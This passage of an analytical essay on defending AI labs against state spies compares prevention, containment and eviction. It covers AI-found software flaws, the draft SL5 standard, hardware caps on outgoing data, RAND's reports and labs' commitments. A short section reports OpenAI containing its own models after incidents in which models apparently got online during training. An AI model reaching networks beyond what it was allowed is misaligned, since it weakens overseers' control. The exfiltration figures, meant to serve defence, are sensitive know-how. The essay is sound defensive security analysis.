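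Whether to fix weak points in advance or only after they are attacked depends on how much the defender knows and how much a successful attack would cost. Suppose a lab has ten possible weak points, each costing $1 million to fix. Attackers would find only three worth using, but the lab doesn't know which. Fixing all ten costs $10 million. Waiting leads to three successful attacks and three repairs, so if each attack costs the lab $1 million, waiting costs $6 million in total and is the better choice. Fixing all ten becomes cheaper once each attack costs more than about $2.3 million, and a lab would probably put the loss of its best model far above that. If the lab could find out in advance which three points matter, it could fix only those for $3 million.

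### Is AI making entry cheaper or more expensive?

AI that finds software flaws could give defenders that kind of foresight, or give attackers more ways in. The largest test so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before similar models became widely available.

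Within weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser. Companies using another Anthropic model on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Much of the internet, however, depends on free software that volunteers maintain. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in such software. The company had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers and knew of fixes for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Checking the findings by hand takes most of the effort, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 421 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard when the project was nearly five months old. These figures suggest about 100 fixes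 a month. At that rate, fixing the flaws already reported would take more than three years. The real situation is probably better, because some fixes go unrecorded and many reports were recent.

People also disagree about how many of these flaws matter. Garrity, whose employer sells information about software flaws, found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

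Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but its advantage at finding them was unclear because Glasswing also brought a large rise in spending on the search. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a very heavily checked piece of software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues instead that the main advance was in discovering unknown flaws. Whichever view is right, the curl result is encouraging for labs because it suggests that a defender who keeps searching can leave little for the next model to find.

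Attackers who get better at exploiting flaws benefit even if they find no new ones. A published fix shows where the flaw was, and they can attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Built In reports that the average time between a flaw's announcement and its exploitation was 12 hours by April 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that attackers exploit 28.3% of listed flaws within a day, although that is probably a share of only the flaws that attackers exploit at all. A lab that takes two weeks to test and install updates is exposed for most of that time.

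AI can carry out the rest of an attack too, at least on a weak network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. The model took it over in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the test shows little about how it would do against a lab with good monitoring. An agent that works fast and carelessly might be easier to catch than a patient human.

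Skilled attackers may benefit from Mythos-like models sooner than defenders. Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios that hackers won't face the same learning curve, because they already know how to exploit software (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026).

The more flaws an attacker can find, the more thorough a defender has to be. If a lab has fixed 90% of the flaws in its software and an attacker finds one at random, there is a 90% chance that the lab has already fixed it. If AI lets the attacker find ten, the chance that the lab has fixed all ten falls to 35%. To raise that chance back to 90%, the lab would need to have fixed 99% of the flaws.

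Breaking in through software flaws probably became easier in 2026 for most targets, since attackers can use new flaws within hours and many maintainers need months to fix them. AI labs could be an exception. They have the best models before anyone else, can use them to search all the software they run for flaws, and can fix their own code in days. A lab that also installed other developers' fixes within hours and removed software it couldn't fix might be harder to enter than it was a year ago. No lab seems to have published evidence that it has managed this.

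Finding software flaws does little to block other ways in, such as a contractor's reused password or an employee who works for a spy service. Anthropic's advice to companies during this period includes requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping complete logs, partly because these measures help whether or not a particular software fix arrives in time.

### When is each side right?

The case for putting prevention first is strongest when a lab still lacks cheap basic measures, or when the first theft would do most of the harm. Putting prevention first is also right when intruders could finish copying the weights before the lab could respond, although barriers close to the weights will usually help more in that case than barriers at the perimeter.

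The next dollar is better spent on finding and removing intruders when spending it on prevention would hardly change how often a state gets in, and when the harm grows with the time an intruder spends inside. The lab also has to be able to detect intruders within weeks or months and slow their return. Otherwise, spending on removal will mostly just interrupt them briefly.

A lab can test part of this by hiring one team of friendly hackers before a major prevention upgrade and an equally skilled team afterwards. It would compare how long each team takes to get in, and how long it then takes to reach a dummy copy of the weights. If the upgrade barely changes the time to get in, the lab probably has enough of that kind of prevention against attackers of that skill. If a team that has got in needs only a few hours to reach the dummy copy, faster detection won't save the real weights until the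 lab has added barriers around them.

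## What do published security standards for AI labs put first?

The main published standards for AI labs focus mostly on stopping an intruder who is already inside from stealing the model weights. They include ways to detect intruders but much less on removing them. None makes scheduled rebuilds or staff rotation a central defence, although one lists rotation among many other measures.

### The draft SL5 standard

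In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of a standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. It is meant for a lab close to automating AI research and facing a state operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Their task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. They thank security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but this doesn't mean the companies endorse the draft.

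The lab does its most sensitive work on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the model weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, so its machines can reject code altered after signing. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave, so researchers, and AI models doing research, run their experiments elsewhere on the air-gapped network.

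The draft also sorts every job into one of five tiers of vetting. Everyone fills in a long background disclosure form, and for the top two tiers the lab also interviews the employee and their references. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Only people in the highest tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a top state and suggest that labs may need the government's help.

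The draft leans heavily towards prevention and containment. By a rough count, it contains 43 controls, of which 14 deal with purchases and suppliers and 11 with networks, encryption and the separation of systems. Only a few are mainly about finding an attacker who is already inside, such as a programme to detect disloyal staff and periodic inspections of hardware.

It has no control for scheduled staff rotation or for periodic rebuilds, although the NIST catalogue it builds on does have one for rebuilds. The closest it comes to staff rotation is a NIST note on two-person approval, which suggests that "organizations consider rotating dual authorization duties" to make collusion harder. That means changing who approves requests, which is much easier than moving people to new jobs.

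The draft does include a partial substitute for rebuilding. It requires accelerators to check their own software at startup and prove to other machines what they are running. A lab can then refuse to send weights to a machine that fails the check. This could catch some tampering sooner than a rebuild every three months, but it covers only the accelerators. It also fails if an attacker has compromised the part of the chip that does the checking.

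This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features. A lab could start rotating administrators or rebuilding servers with much less notice, so the absence of these measures doesn't mean that the task force considered and rejected them. The full standard will build on existing American government baselines, including the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, and Thiergart and colleagues expect it to include most of those baselines' controls. The draft is good evidence of what a lab has to start early, but weak evidence of how it should divide its effort once everything is in place.

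### A physical cap on outgoing data

The draft's main containment measure is hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. An intruder who takes over a server may be able to switch off a software limit, but can't remotely increase the capacity of a slow cable. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to prevent theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected".

Network speeds are usually given in bits per second, and there are eight bits in a byte, so a terabyte is eight trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, copying a terabyte takes 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours. At one megabit per second, it takes about 93 days. (Earlier sections gave 23 days for two terabytes at one mega*byte* per second, or eight megabits per second.) A thief who compresses the weights first will finish sooner, so RAND advised labs to set limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller.

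The table shows how a cap gives the lab more time to detect a thief. It assumes that the thief starts copying a terabyte on arrival and copies as fast as the cap allows, that the chance of discovery is the same every day, and that the lab removes the thief as soon as it discovers them. The third column uses the median of 122 days that Mandiant found for espionage in 2025.

| Cap per second | Time to copy one terabyte | Thefts stopped if median discovery takes 122 days | Median discovery time needed to stop 90% of thefts |
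|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 2.2 hours | Under 0.1% | 40 minutes |
| 100 megabits | 22 hours | 0.5% | 7 hours |
| 10 megabits | 9 days | 5% | 3 days |
| 1 megabit | 93 days | 41% | 4 weeks |
| 0.1 megabits | 2.5 years | Over 99% | 9 months |

With a cap of one gigabit per second, the lab would have to find intruders within minutes or hours, far faster than anything in the public record. With a cap of one megabit per second, it would have to find them within about a month. That is still much faster than the companies in Mandiant's data, but a lab could work towards it.

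The bottom row is probably too optimistic about discovery, because some intruders are never found. But at that speed, the cap may work even if the lab never finds them. David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months. If he is right, a model that takes 2.5 years to steal will be badly out of date before the thief has all of it.

A tight cap also makes theft easier to notice. If a thief uses the whole allowance, no legitimate results can leave the enclave, and researchers will soon complain. A thief who takes only a tenth of the allowance to stay hidden needs ten times as long. The draft also calls for bandwidth accounting, which lets a lab compare the data that left with the data its staff meant to send.

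### How tight can the cap be?

Thiergart and colleagues list the numerical threshold as an open question and say that it should depend on the size of the model and the attacker the lab has in mind. RAND's 2024 benchmarks do include figures, as examples rather than rules.

| Level in RAND's 2024 benchmarks | Example of a limit | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|---|
| SL3, for researchers who run their own code on the weights | 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years |
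| SL4, for all continuous connections | 5% of the weights' size per year | 20 years |
| SL5, for everything leaving an isolated network, including on disks | 50 gigabytes per month | 20 months |

The SL5 figure, which looks the loosest, is meant to work with other controls. Several people must approve anything that leaves, and a lab at SL5 must also apply the limits from the lower levels. Still, a fixed number of gigabytes protects a small model less than a large one, so a percentage of the model's size is a better rule.

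A cap works only if the weights are much larger than the results people need to take out. This is usually realistic for a model that a lab uses internally. One megabit per second is enough for about 20,000 words of plain text every second. The draft suggests ways to send even less, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before they leave. A lab can also move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, but each one gives an intruder another possible route to the weights.

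Public services are much harder to cap. If 100 million people each receive 500 words a day from a model, about 300 gigabytes of legitimate text leaves each day, or a terabyte every three or four days. A cap loose enough for that traffic would do little to hinder a thief. The draft avoids this problem because its network has no publicly accessible systems, but labs earn much of their money from models they offer to the public. RAND's experts disagreed about whether caps would disrupt legitimate work, perhaps partly because they had different uses in mind.

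Keeping copies of a model in several places also weakens a cap on outgoing data. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each can send out one megabit per second, a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in about nine days. A lab would therefore need to cap the combined output of all its enclaves.

The draft also makes research harder. It forbids direct network links between enclaves, so any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. Training one model across several data centres normally requires them to exchange large amounts of data constantly, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make such training infeasible. The disks are also a security risk, because a network cap can't stop somebody from walking out with one. The lab has to rely on guards, searches and the two-person rule to prevent that.

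### Why a cap can't protect algorithmic insights

An insight that fits in ten kilobytes would pass through a one-megabit-per-second connection in less than a tenth of a second. The strictest limit among RAND's examples, 400 kilobytes per hour, still allows more than 60,000 words of text through each hour. An employee who understands the insight can also explain it to someone in person, without sending any data.

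RAND left algorithmic insights out of its 2024 study but has since covered them in a separate report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts. It identifies 44 attack methods, six of them added specifically for insights. These six include reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation, and learning from former staff. The experts ranked human spying as the biggest concern, and thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

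Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. A thief still needs computing power and skilled engineers to use an insight, but can apply it to several generations of models. Some insights lose their value within weeks and others keep it for years, so a lab would waste a lot of effort by protecting them all equally.

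Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments their main defence. A lab at the second of their five levels shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third level adds formal lists of who may see what, the fourth adds encryption between compartments, and the fifth bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. These rules apply containment to people as well as computers, because a spy on one team learns only what that team knows.

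Compartments also make detection easier. If 2,000 people know a lab's secrets, dividing them into ten equal compartments cuts the number of suspects in a leak from 2,000 to 200. The report's fourth level also includes "canary traps", in which the lab plants false information. If each group receives a slightly different false detail, the version that leaks shows which group it came from.

The same level includes mandatory vacations and duty rotations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore give staff rotation some support, but it is one of 39 measures they add at that level. Rotation would be harder at their highest level, which limits each person to one top compartment, although a lab could still rotate people within a compartment.

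Another of the 39 measures is a short hardware life cycle with mandatory replacement dates. This is the closest any of these documents comes to a scheduled clean-room rebuild. Replacing laptops on schedule could remove malware hidden in their firmware, but a lab couldn't afford to replace a whole training cluster this way.

These measures would change daily life at a lab much more than limiting the data sent over a cable would. The highest level includes travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work on insights. Experts from intelligence agencies mostly considered the more advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't resolve this disagreement, but describe what each level of protection would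 require and leave labs to decide which insights justify it.

### Detection in the middle, isolation at the top

RAND's 2024 benchmarks, though now dated, introduce most of their detection measures at SL3 and SL4. At SL3, staff check samples of the traffic to and from the weights, software monitors for unusual activity, and the security team frequently searches for signs of a break-in. The lab also plants decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights, though many of RAND's experts thought decoys were ineffective.

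SL4 goes further by requiring the lab to match all traffic to and from the weights against a small set of known uses, and to investigate anything that doesn't match. The lab sends its logs over a one-way link to a separate network so that an intruder can't edit them. It also runs software that continually tries to smuggle data out, to test whether the isolation works.

At SL5, the new measures mostly isolate the weights further, verify hardware and restrict suppliers. RAND adds device inspections but no new network monitoring. In the insights report, three of the 39 additions at the fourth level come under threat detection and incident response, and none at the fifth level do. The levels in both reports are cumulative, so a lab at the fifth level keeps all the detection from the lower ones. But the additional protection against the most capable states comes mainly from barriers, perhaps because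 the experts didn't expect monitoring to catch such attackers reliably.

Eviction gets less attention. At SL1, RAND recommends tools for quickly removing compromised devices and accounts, and at SL2 it adds a funded response team on call at all hours. The higher levels add more people and more experience with state hackers, but no separate procedure for removing a state intruder. This is a gap because a state intruder is much harder to remove than the opportunistic hackers SL2 is meant to stop.

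### What did experts rank highest?

A newer set of rankings, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), gives response more prominence. It is based on consultation with more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society. Fourteen scored each proposal's importance in a workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each would be to carry out. The table shows the priorities most relevant to intruders. The last column is a judgement about which kind of defence each one mainly supports.

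| Priority | Rank for importance | Rank for cost-effectiveness | Mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats and incidents | 2 | 6 | Detection |
| Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it | 4 | Outside the top ten | Containment |
| Tamper-resistant hardware for weights | 8 | Outside the top ten | Containment |
| Standards for red teams | Outside the top ten | 2 | Testing of all defences |
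| Plans and playbooks for responding to incidents | Outside the top ten | 3 | Detection and eviction |
| Government-supported background checks | Outside the top ten | 10 | Prevention |

The experts considered hardware that contains intruders important but not especially cost-effective, and response playbooks the reverse. This makes sense because a new kind of chip takes years to develop, whereas a lab could write and rehearse an eviction plan in a few months. The ratings also support a modest version of the case for removal, which is that labs should prepare their response now because doing so is relatively easy.

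Sharing information helps because a state may attack several labs in the same way. If each of three labs had a 30% chance of noticing an intruder in a given month, the chance that at least one would notice is 66%, and it could then warn the others. The benefit would be smaller against hackers like the BRICKSTORM group, who used different malware and internet addresses for each victim, so labs would have to share the attackers' methods as well as lists of files and addresses.

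These rankings are a poor guide to how a lab should spend its budget. Gekker and colleagues use "cost" to mean effort and difficulty of coordination as well as money, and their score also rises if few people are already working on a problem. The priority ranked highest for importance was a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI, which no lab can buy. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and security audits, and red-team standards came second for cost-effectiveness. They disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND asked its reviewers to check for bias. Scheduled rebuilds and staff rotation appear in neither top ten.

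### What have the labs committed to?

OpenAI's newest commitments are mostly about containing its own models. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that the company was making this change after a series of incidents. On 18 November, OpenAI set out its wider approach to research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. For research jobs, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

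Some of this should also help against spies. A training cluster without live internet access gives a thief one less way to send out the weights. But it isn't necessarily as isolated as the network in the draft SL5 standard, because it may still have links to the company's offices. An intruder could try to copy the weights to an office computer and send them out from there.

A 35-second stop is impressive, but the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. At one gigabit per second, about 4.4 gigabytes could leave in that time, less than half a percent of a terabyte. If the lab takes four months to notice the thief, stopping that quickly makes no difference. Halting a model's output also wouldn't necessarily stop an intruder who was copying the weights as an ordinary file.

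Anthropic's limit on outgoing bandwidth is the same kind of measure as the cap in the draft SL5 standard. It is evidence that a lab can keep working under such a cap, but not that the cap would stop a top spy service, an attacker Anthropic treats as out of scope.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's published safety framework tied a model's security to RAND's levels, with stronger protection for models that could speed up or automate AI research. A target level gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. But each of RAND's levels combines prevention, containment and detection, so the target doesn't show which the company would fund first.

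None of these documents shows what the labs spend. Counting the measures they list doesn't show it either, because a single item, such as a shielded building, might cost more than years of threat hunting. The closest thing to a budget is RAND's 2024 staffing guidance, which called for a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, at SL3, and about 100 people at SL4. A lab could meet either figure whether its team spent most of its time installing updates or hunting for intruders.
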